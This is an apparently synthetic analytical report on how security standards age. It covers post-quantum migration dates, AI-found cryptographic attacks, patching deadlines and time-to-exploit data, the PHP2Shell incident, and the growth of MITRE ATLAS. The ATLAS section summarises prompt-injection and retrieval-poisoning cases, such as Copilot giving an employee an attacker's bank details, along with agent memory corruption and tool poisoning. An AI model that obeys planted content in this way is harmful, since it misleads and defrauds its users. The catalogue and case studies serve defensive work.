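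On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of the competition. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack on it. Techzine reports in *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* that they broke the scheme in 62 minutes. They needed only one core of an ordinary processor, and even the strongest version of SIKE took less than a day to break.

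SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. The scheme also required each side to publish how its map acted on certain points. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show that this information revealed the secret map. The theorem was older than SIKE, but for 11 years nobody had published the connection between them.

In June 2022, the computing resources needed for the best known attack on SIKE gave no sign that it would soon be broken. Its developers had even introduced shorter keys in 2019, because new analyses suggested that attacks would need more resources than previously thought. Longer keys could not make SIKE secure after the break, because the new attack's running time grows too slowly with key length.

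A new attack can also weaken a standard enough for cheaper computing to make breaking it practical later. SHA-1's designers intended that finding a collision would take about 2^80 operations. The 2005 attack cut this to 2^69, a factor of about 2,000. Further improvements to the attack and 12 years of advances in hardware then made finding a collision practical.

A recent case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST advanced to the third round of a later competition in May 2026. NIST liked its speed but asked for more analysis of its security assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides, traces how HAWK came to depend on a more specialised mathematical problem as its security proofs became more rigorous. In July, Anthropic published an attack, found with its Mythos Preview model, that halves HAWK's effective key size. At 128-bit strength, for example, this would reduce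 an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Unlike SIKE, HAWK might remain secure with larger keys, but it would lose some of the compactness that made it attractive.

Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic's Mythos model then found an attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, by exploiting a symmetry the reviewers had missed. Years of expert review are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, at least for designs that rest on new mathematics. But a standards body can now pay for the same kind of search before it publishes a standard.

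### How NIST sets dates

NIST expresses the strength of an algorithm in bits, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. RSA has a strength of about 80 bits with a 1024-bit key and 112 bits with a 2048-bit key. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, rates RSA with a 3072-bit key at 128 bits, the same as P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme with 256-bit keys.

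NIST sets a minimum strength for each period, and all algorithms below it lose approval at the same time. Organisations may still use a "deprecated" algorithm if they accept some risk, but they may not use a "disallowed" one to protect anything new. NIST can still permit "legacy use" of a disallowed algorithm, such as checking a signature made years earlier. For digital signatures, NIST deprecated the 80-bit level from 2011 and disallowed it after 2013. It had planned to disallow the 112-bit level from 2031.

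A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at every key length in practical use, so NIST needs a retirement date for these schemes as a whole as well as for each security strength. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed such dates, but it was still a draft on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list in August 2026.

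The binding deadlines come from Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026 and which Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026) reprints. They cover federal systems that the government classes as high-value or high-impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* gives separate dates for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and for signatures. Together with NIST's proposal, the schedule is:

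| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates 112-bit public-key algorithms, including 2048-bit RSA | Draft |
| 31 December 2030 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum key establishment | In force |
| 31 December 2031 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum signatures | In force |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows all public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break | Draft |

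For priority systems, the order brings the change forward by four to five years. A budget office memorandum, as summarised by Encryption Consulting, requires other federal agencies to align their plans with NIST's draft and finish by 2035. Key establishment comes first because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a suitable computer exists. If a medical record must stay secret for ten years, encryption applied in 2026 has to withstand attacks until 2036. Signatures are less urgent because they are mostly at risk only once an attacker is able to forge them.

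The dates are partly a guess about engineering. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that specialists' estimates of the physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million by 2019. Physics World reports that the figure has since dropped to a million, then 100,000 and then 10,000. It has halved about every ten months since 2012, though the estimates assume different kinds of hardware and are not strictly comparable.

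Attacks on the replacement standards have also begun to improve. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's 2024 post-quantum standards, faster than earlier methods. It is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and at real key sizes it is slower than existing attacks. This is not yet a serious weakness by the definition used for the table of lifetimes, but thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that it lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in both standards. A review group of more than 20 cryptographers advised organisations to keep migrating, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

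Two days later the US National Security Agency issued an advisory, and AI laboratories and other large companies jointly urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography. According to thezvi, unpublished results at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted these warnings. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, which NIST's draft would permit until 2035. Browser makers can end a standard's use well before its official date. In 2020 the main browsers dropped TLS 1.0 a year before it was formally withdrawn.

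### The November 2026 findings on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on 1024-bit RSA, both produced largely by AI agents. One is about forging signatures without factoring the key. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria had demonstrated such a forgery in September, using a method from 2007 and 1,380 core-years. DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers from both institutions, repeated the forgery on the same key using 391 core-years, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

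At an assumed three cents per core-hour, 391 core-years cost about $100,000. Factoring the key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. Scaling up from RSA-250 with the factoring formula gives about 540,000. The saving compared with September came mostly from better code and organisation rather than from a new way to break RSA, so it is an example of gradual failure.

The attacker must first get the signing service to process about four billion chosen inputs, and the attack doesn't reveal the private key. DeepMind used a software imitation of the signing device, whereas the September team had attacked real hardware. The paper shows that padding, the fixed data that many systems add before signing, stops making the attack harder if the attacker controls slightly more than half of the block. The attack doesn't apply to devices that compute a message's fingerprint themselves.

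For one common type of short fingerprint, DeepMind estimated that its method is about 1,600 times faster than the earlier algorithm, but nobody has run the method at a realistic key size. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), whose title means "outdated encryption cracked in seconds", is misleading about what the agents did, because the actual computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores.

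The other paper is about factoring many keys in one batch. After preparation that takes about as much effort as breaking one key, each further 1024-bit key would take about a thirtieth of that effort. On those figures, breaking 100 keys would take roughly as much effort as breaking four does now. The result is still theoretical because nobody has implemented the algorithm. If it holds up, it matters for forecasts like Lenstra and Verheul's, which estimate the effort of attacking one key at a time.

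Neither paper shortens the life of a current standard for new signatures. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for that purpose after 2013 and that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The findings do weaken the case for legacy use, in which NIST still lets organisations check old 1024-bit signatures. A forger who meets the conditions could make a new document look like an old one. An independent record of when each document was signed would reduce that risk.

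Whether 2048-bit keys are still strong enough depends on the threshold. The September method lowers the estimated work from 2^112 to 2^90 operations when a service signs raw inputs without padding, as Cloudflare's Privacy Pass and Apple's iCloud Private Relay do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. That is below the 112 bits of security NIST expects of a 2048-bit key, but still about 33 million times the work of the 1024-bit forgery, or about 13 billion core-years when scaled up from DeepMind's result.

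### Standards without a single hard problem

Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, quotes the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio as saying that secure cryptography "is built on hard mathematical problems". Lenstra and Verheul could therefore measure the strength of RSA and the resources of its attackers on the same scale, and calculate when attackers would be able to break it. Most security standards don't allow a comparable calculation. Nobody can say how many operations it takes to get past a company's staff training or a filter meant to stop jailbreaks of a language model.

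WEP and TLS 1.0 each combined several components and failed because of how their designers had combined them. WEP lasted four years because it used the RC4 cipher in an unsafe way, though RC4 itself remained in use for web connections until 2015. TLS 1.0 lasted 12 years, and the attack on it worked however strong the cipher was. With only two cases and such different lifetimes, it is hard to say whether combinations generally fail sooner than their parts.

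If an attacker needs only one of a standard's requirements to fail, the standard is likely to fail sooner than a typical requirement would. Suppose a standard has ten requirements, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year. Each would last 20 years on average, but if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in the first year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Overlapping safeguards have the opposite effect. If an attacker must defeat two independent controls, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail in the same year is only 0.25%. An evaluator therefore has to know whether an attacker must defeat one control or several before using the lifetimes of cryptographic standards to estimate how long another standard will last.

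Failures are also harder to recognise outside cryptography. Anyone could confirm within minutes that SHA-1 had failed by checking a published collision, but a breach at a certified company may reflect poor implementation rather than a flaw in the standard, and the company may never publish the details. Failure dates for management standards would therefore be far more disputable than those for DES or MD5.

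The delay between the break and the withdrawal of a cryptographic standard is probably a better guide to other security standards than the standard's lifetime is. Old equipment, long contracts and copied legal text cause the delay, and they are at least as common outside cryptography. Other standards bodies may find it harder to withdraw a standard early, as NIST did with SHA-1 for signatures, because NIST relied on a published estimate of how much an attack would cost.

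## Patching deadlines and the speed of exploitation

Many security standards require organisations to install a patch, an update that fixes a security flaw, within a set number of days. Comparing this deadline with how quickly attackers start using new flaws makes it unusually easy to see when the requirement is losing effectiveness.

Patching deadlines can stay the same for a long time. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, has given companies one month to install important patches since its first version in 2004. Later versions mainly changed which patches the deadline covers, and since 2024 it has covered only critical ones. Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme launched in 2014, allows 14 days for fixes to critical or high-risk flaws.

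The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has changed its deadlines more often. It sets them for civilian federal agencies through binding operational directives (BODs):

| Directive | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02 | April 2019 | 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high-severity ones, on systems reachable from the internet |
| BOD 22-01 | November 2021 | Usually two weeks for flaws that attackers already use, or six months for those with identifiers from before 2021 |
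| BOD 26-04 | June 2026 | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade, depending on risk |

The 2021 directive also set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says one reason for the latest change is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadline now depends on four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control. According to the deadline table reproduced in InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, agencies have three days to fix a flaw if at least three of the answers indicate higher risk. If all four do, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports.

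Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The directive also relaxes some deadlines. Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

### Measuring time to exploit

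Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports the mean, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives Mandiant's figures for three years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports the median, counted from the day a flaw's CVE identifier (its standard public label) appears. It also gives the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives that share for 2024. *The Collapse*, from the campaigning website Zero Day Clock, has the longest series of medians.

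| Period | Google, mean | Zero Day Clock, median | VulnCheck, median | VulnCheck, attacked by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days | 771 days | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 84 days | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 6 days | – | – |
| 2024 | −1 day | 4 hours | – | 23.6% |
| 2025 | −7 days | 0 days | 120 days | 29.0% |
| First half of 2026 | – | – | 80 days | 23.4% |

Estimates of the time to exploitation in 2025 include minus seven days, zero and 120 days, partly because the sources count different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw it added to its list of exploited flaws during the year, however old. Of the 884 it added in 2025, 111 had been public for more than four years before the first known attack.

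Google's mean time to exploit is low partly because flaws exploited before a patch exists count as negative. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although defenders had ten days to patch nine of the ten. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes Google's figure to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out. That is a fair reading, but the mean doesn't show that this happens with most exploited flaws.

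Zero Day Clock's series falls fastest, but Zero Day Clock does not explain its method. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, much of the fall could be an artefact, because flaws from 2018 have had eight years for a late first attack to occur, while flaws from 2025 have had very little time. VulnCheck's data give an idea of how large this effect can be. Leaving out the 320 flaws in its 2025 list that attackers first used more than a year after publication would cut the median time from publication to first attack from 120 days to less than a month, with no change in how attackers behaved.

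These figures describe only flaws with a known attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVE identifiers, so a median of 80 days doesn't predict when attackers will exploit a typical flaw, if they ever do. The first attack may also go unseen for months, which makes the measured time too long. The number of exploited flaws detected depends on where people look for attacks. For the same six months, VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 and reported 82 on CISA's list.

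### A fixed deadline against faster attackers

To estimate what a deadline achieves, an evaluator needs the share of exploited flaws that attackers are already using when the deadline arrives. A simple model for a deadline of D days after the patch is:

F(D) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − 2^(−D/h))

Here p is the share of flaws already being exploited when the patch comes out, and h is the number of days attackers take to start exploiting half of the rest. Suppose p is 20% and h is 30 days, and then attackers get faster, so h drops to 10 days while p stays the same.

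| Deadline | Attacked before the deadline, h = 30 | Attacked before the deadline, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 90% |
| 14 days | 42% | 70% |
| 3 days | 25% | 35% |

An organisation that always patches on the last day allowed by the 30-day rule used to fix 40% of exploited flaws before attackers used them, but now fixes only 10% in time. The unchanged rule has therefore lost three quarters of its effectiveness, while the 14-day rule has lost about half and the three-day rule about an eighth. No deadline can bring the share of flaws exploited before they are patched below 20%, because the deadline starts only when a patch is available.

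These percentages count flaws rather than victims. The first attack on a flaw may hit a single company while thousands of others still have weeks to patch safely. The model therefore probably overestimates how much a rule's effectiveness falls, as measured by successful attacks on compliant organisations.

VulnCheck's data allow only a partial check of the model because they have a cut-off at 31 days but none at three or 14. Attackers had started using 336 of the 884 flaws in the 2025 data (38.0%) by 31 days after publication, and 191 of the 495 in the data for the first half of 2026 (38.6%). A one-month deadline, counted from publication, therefore came too late for almost the same share of flaws in both periods, even though the median time to exploit fell by a third. The median fell largely because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the list.

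The total stayed steady because two changes roughly cancelled out. Fewer of the flaws were under attack by publication day, but attackers were quicker to start on the rest. The share of these remaining flaws that were attacked within the next month rose from 13% in 2025 to 20% in early 2026. A deadline can make a difference for these flaws, so the rise is some evidence that a one-month rule has become weaker. However, this evidence rests on half a year of data, and the mix of products also changed. Content management systems, mostly WordPress plug-ins, made up a third of the 2026 list, an unusually large share.

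Many organisations miss patching deadlines. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and Paubox puts the median time for a full fix at 43 days. This is a failure to implement the standard rather than a sign of the standard becoming less effective, and a shorter deadline won't necessarily help an organisation that already misses the longer one.

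### AI-assisted discovery and the PHP emergency

AI can make a patching rule less effective by helping attackers exploit a flaw sooner, which is CISA's concern, or by producing more flaws than organisations have time to patch. According to VulnCheck, the number of new CVE identifiers was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

*The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes one such discovery, of a bug that could crash the operating system OpenBSD. Provos added the code containing the bug in 1998, and it survived 27 years of unusually careful review until Anthropic's Mythos model found it in April 2026. Provos then found it again using cheaper models, including one that anyone can download, and estimates that auditing a piece of software costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. Provos argues that spending more on AI now finds more flaws, while nothing comparable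 has sped up the installation of patches.

In October 2026 this became a practical problem for much of the internet. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Calif's researchers relied on both AI tools and their own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Researchers had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

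The PHP Foundation planned to release the patches on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the Foundation's account of what went wrong. On 20 October the flaws' identifiers began to circulate online, along with false information about their severity, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a software security company, released software containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers analyse the fix. Scanning tools named after the flaws had appeared nearly four hours earlier, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

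Many organisations took their websites down until they could patch them. The UK took 32 government services offline, and the Australian Signals Directorate took down the site carrying its own advice on the flaws. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the patches came out, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, and eventually millions. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that a decoy server Amazon runs to study attackers recorded a much earlier attempt, on 17 October.

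CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to act. At that point the only confirmed successes were against decoys. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* describes attackers running code on servers that researchers had deliberately made easy to attack. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. But about three weeks after the patch, there were still only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The attack depends on details of each server that are hard to learn from outside.

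The time to exploit for these flaws is minus four days if an attack on Amazon's decoy counts as exploitation, but it could be as long as a week if only a confirmed break-in counts. The 14-day patching deadline in Cyber Essentials fell on 4 November, and the card industry's one-month deadline fell on 21 November. A company could have met either deadline while its servers faced two weeks or more of attempted attacks, though very few of those attempts seem to have worked.

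Most servers went unpatched for even longer. According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), 32.5 million PHP services were running a vulnerable version nearly a week after the release, about three quarters of those that disclosed their version. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched on 19 November. These counts are probably too high, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official fix, so a deadline that starts when a patch is released never applies to them.

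### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Defenders can use the same tools, and in the PHP case they used them first. Calif found the flaws about ten weeks before the earliest known attempt to exploit them. Cloudflare had protections running for its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the public announcement.

VulnCheck's wider figures also favour defenders so far. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that it could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. In the first half of 2026, attackers used roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, similar to its figures for 2024 and 2025, even though far more flaws were being published. VulnCheck concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect and that better models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. Kutscher also does not regard the 2025 breaches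 as a direct result of AI.

That evidence stops in June 2026, and both models and attackers' methods have changed since then. Moses (2026) reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys received requests from AI agents that criminals were using in their campaigns. Old flaws may not keep appearing at such a high rate, though. Jake Williams, a security consultant cited by The Vanguard USA, expects more to surface but thinks the supply of easy ones is limited.

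There is much less evidence that AI speeds up fixing. In Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company's models produced 23,019 findings. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVE identifiers, and more than 150 had passed Anthropic's deadline for disclosure. Some findings may be duplicates or too minor to need an identifier, but the gap suggests that people are having trouble keeping up with what the models find. Someone also has to install a patch before it protects anyone, even if AI writes it in an hour.

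Provos thinks defenders can't keep up with attackers by patching faster, and would rather limit what an attacker can do after exploiting any flaw. One such control blocks unapproved outbound connections from servers. Using public breach reports, Provos estimated that three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the attacks, and AI has made them cheaper to set up. Attackers may find ways around these controls too, but exploiting a flaw before the patching deadline would not be enough. The confirmed PHP break-ins mainly involved firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. A rule that kept those pages off the internet would probably have stopped most of the break-ins, even on unpatched firewalls.

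## How catalogues of attacks on machine learning grow

CISA and VulnCheck record roughly when attackers first used each software flaw. For attacks on machine learning, the closest equivalent is the release history of the technique catalogues. It shows when editors recognised a kind of attack, but not when attackers began using it or how often they succeed.

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft created in October 2020, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when it was relaunched as ATLAS in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). Some of these weren't specific to AI, since MITRE had imported several techniques and 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK.

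| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| By May 2024 | – | – | 82 | – |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 | – |
| May 2026 | 101 | About 69 | About 170 | 57 |

The figures for 2021 and September 2025 come from MITRE's release notes, including MITRE (2021) for October 2021 and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The others are less certain. The count of 82 entries comes from an undated copy held by MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about threats. The copy was made before MISP changed its web links in May 2024, and MITRE's original may already have been larger.

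MITRE ATLAS grew from 84 techniques in November 2025 (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*) to 101 in May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) also gives 84 techniques, with 56 sub-techniques, but assigns both figures to the February 2026 release. It may have repeated the November count, since Vectra AI describes further additions in February. EC-Council, a training and certification company, gives a total of 170 techniques and sub-techniques but doesn't name the release it counted. If it counted the May release, 69 of the 170 are sub-techniques.

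### How fast ATLAS has grown

If a catalogue grows from N₁ to N₂ entries in a time t, and grows by the same percentage each year, its doubling time is:

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

ATLAS grew from 47 entries in June 2021 to 112 in September 2025. That is a factor of 2.38 in 4.25 years, which gives a doubling time of about 3.4 years (4.25 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.38). Over the next eight months, the catalogue grew to about 170 entries, a factor of 1.52, which gives a doubling time of about 13 months.

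The November count makes it possible to divide those eight months in two:

| Period | Growth in entries | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 to September 2025 | 47 to 112 | 1.3 | 3.4 years |
| September 2025 to May 2026 | 112 to 170 | 7.3 | 13 months |
| September to November 2025 only | 112 to 140 | 14 | 6 months |
| November 2025 to May 2026 only | 140 to 170 | 5 | 21 months |

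Nearly half of the recent growth therefore came in two months. The doubling times also depend on when the recent period starts. The September 2025 release added 15 entries, almost all of them about AI agents. If it removed none, ATLAS had 97 entries just before. Counting those 15 in the recent period lengthens the earlier period's doubling time to about four years and shortens the recent period's to about ten months.

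Two or three data points can't show whether growth is exponential. If ATLAS doubled in size every 13 months, it would reach 706 entries, the current size of ATT&CK's main catalogue, in the summer of 2028. At a steady five entries a month, it would take until 2035. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, but Expel's count for August 2026 was still 101 techniques. Either growth had paused or Expel was using an older release.

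Out-of-date copies of ATLAS are common. In June 2026 MISP still had only 91 ATLAS entries, so anyone measuring growth from its copies would have found an 11% increase in about two years. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to AI agents, cites the January release, although its authors consulted ATLAS in September.

The number of tactics in ATLAS has barely changed. It was 16 in 2021, 15 in September 2025 and 16 again in May 2026. Attackers' goals have stayed much the same, and the catalogue has grown by adding ways to reach them.

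### From generative AI to agents

The early catalogue dealt mainly with models that classify inputs such as images or files. In autumn 2023 MITRE and Microsoft added techniques for attacking generative AI, based on cases that users or security researchers had discovered that year (MITRE, 2023). In one, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plug-in and steal the conversation. In another, researchers altered a language model to state false facts and uploaded it to the largest public collection of models. In a third, prompt injection against MathGPT, a service that answered maths questions, exposed the key the service used to pay for its language model.

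The next group of additions covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who can plant a document where the system will find it may be able to influence the answer. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes how the security company contributed eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the case study, an outsider gets the assistant to give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee pays the attacker.

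Zenity Labs and MITRE developed several of the new entries by breaking that one attack into steps. One entry covers finding out which documents the system searches, another covers writing text that it will retrieve, and a third covers making the answer look trustworthy. This helps defenders, who can look for a way to block each step. It also means that the number of entries a single demonstration adds to the catalogue depends on how detailed the analysis is.

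Agents created more places to attack because they keep memories, use tools and act on other systems. The September 2025 release, also developed with Zenity, added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, including corrupting an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The renaming added no entries, but the new name covers a much wider range of products.

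Earlier updates had widened other entries too. One, visible in the changes to MISP's copy, renamed "GPU Hardware" to "Hardware" and expanded its description to cover other specialised chips and ordinary processors. It also added entries for buying internet domains and for physical countermeasures such as printed patterns that confuse a model. Comparing two releases therefore requires reading the descriptions as well as counting the titles.

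By 2026 ATLAS had entries for poisoning an agent's tools and for "clickbait" meant to lure agents that browse the web. *SoK* (2026), a paper that classifies ways of constructing prompt injections, compares its scheme with ATLAS's entries. ATLAS divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms, which *SoK* treats as delivery channels. ATLAS covers how an attacker constructs the injected text only in three named techniques and in a list of strategies under the entry for jailbreaks. Attackers could invent many new ways to word an injection without increasing the number of entries in ATLAS.

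### More contributors and faster releases

Part of the recent growth comes from a larger effort to find and describe attacks. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works with private companies, started a project called Secure AI to strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, with contributing to the phase that ended in April 2026. The project helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

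If those 45 entries were all added between September 2025 and May 2026, they would make up over three quarters of the catalogue's growth in that period. Some may be older, since the project began in 2024 and Cunningham and Dotter don't give dates for individual additions. They also describe other changes that probably made the catalogue grow faster, including a simpler way for outsiders to propose entries and the move to monthly releases. Before that move, MITRE usually published three to five updates a year, some of which added no techniques.

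The project also helped produce the first Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing major AI incidents soon after they happen. In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the investigators matched the events to ATLAS entries and diagrammed the order of the steps. They then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on. An investigation like this can add entries and show which existing ones matter most.

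Case studies and entries in ATLAS have grown at similar rates. There were about 3.6 entries per case study in June 2021, 3.4 in September 2025 and 3.0 in May 2026. This is consistent with editors adding techniques as they analyse more attacks. The ratios don't show whether attacks became more varied or more people studied them, though both probably happened. A backlog of old attacks is a weaker explanation for the growth, since working through one would normally make a catalogue grow fastest in its first years.

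### How MITRE labels the evidence

Since September 2025 the ATLAS data has included a "technique maturity" field, which records how strong the evidence is that a technique works or that attackers use it. There are three labels:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system |
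| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

Under these definitions, a method that fools an image classifier in a university laboratory is labelled "feasible". The label changes to "demonstrated" if a red team gets the method to work on a realistic system, such as a copy of a bank's identity check, and to "realized" once a criminal uses it. Cunningham and Dotter report that users of the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by these labels.

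The labels let readers separate growth in knowledge from growth in known use. If criminals took up ten techniques that only red teams had demonstrated, MITRE could relabel those entries, and the count of realized techniques would rise by ten while the total stayed at about 170. The count of realized techniques would therefore be a better guide to attackers' behaviour, but it can't go back before September 2025 unless someone applies the labels to earlier releases.

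Under MITRE's definition, one incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so a technique that an attacker used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. The label also doesn't indicate how much the attack cost or how often it failed. Because companies and governments may keep incidents secret, a technique can remain "demonstrated" long after attackers have adopted it.

### Growth of ATT&CK

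ATT&CK is a useful comparison because MITRE maintains both catalogues and organises them in the same way. Its largest part, Enterprise, covers attacks on organisations' computers, networks and cloud services. The counts below come from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2022) and the release notes for October 2023, April 2024, October 2024, April 2026 and October 2026.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries |
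|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 185 | 367 | 552 |
| April 2022 | 191 | 386 | 577 |
| October 2023 | 201 | 424 | 625 |
| April 2024 | 202 | 435 | 637 |
| October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 |
| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

Enterprise grew by about 4.6% a year from April 2021 to October 2026, a rate at which it would double in about 15 years. Between April and October 2026 it gained nine entries, or 1.3%. ATLAS has grown far faster in percentage terms, partly because it started with so few entries. Enterprise gained about 28 entries a year over the full period, and ATLAS gained about 25 a year from June 2021 to May 2026. ATLAS has clearly been adding more entries than Enterprise only since September 2025.

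The two catalogues have also started to overlap more. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. ATLAS had drawn on prompt-injection cases since 2023. The three-year delay may be because ATT&CK relies more on reports of what attackers do, whereas ATLAS accepts realistic demonstrations. Adding the two catalogues' totals would count some attacks twice.

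ATT&CK's longer history also shows that editing alone can change a catalogue's count considerably. When MITRE introduced sub-techniques, it reduced 266 techniques to 156 and added 260 sub-techniques, according to Reiber, Kennedy and Peris. The total rose by 56%, to 416 entries, mainly because the catalogue had become more detailed. In April 2022 MITRE merged two sub-techniques for scheduling tasks, one of them specific to Linux, which removed an entry although attackers could still do the same thing. In October 2026 the mobile catalogue went from 77 techniques to 78 because MITRE restored one it had retired years earlier.

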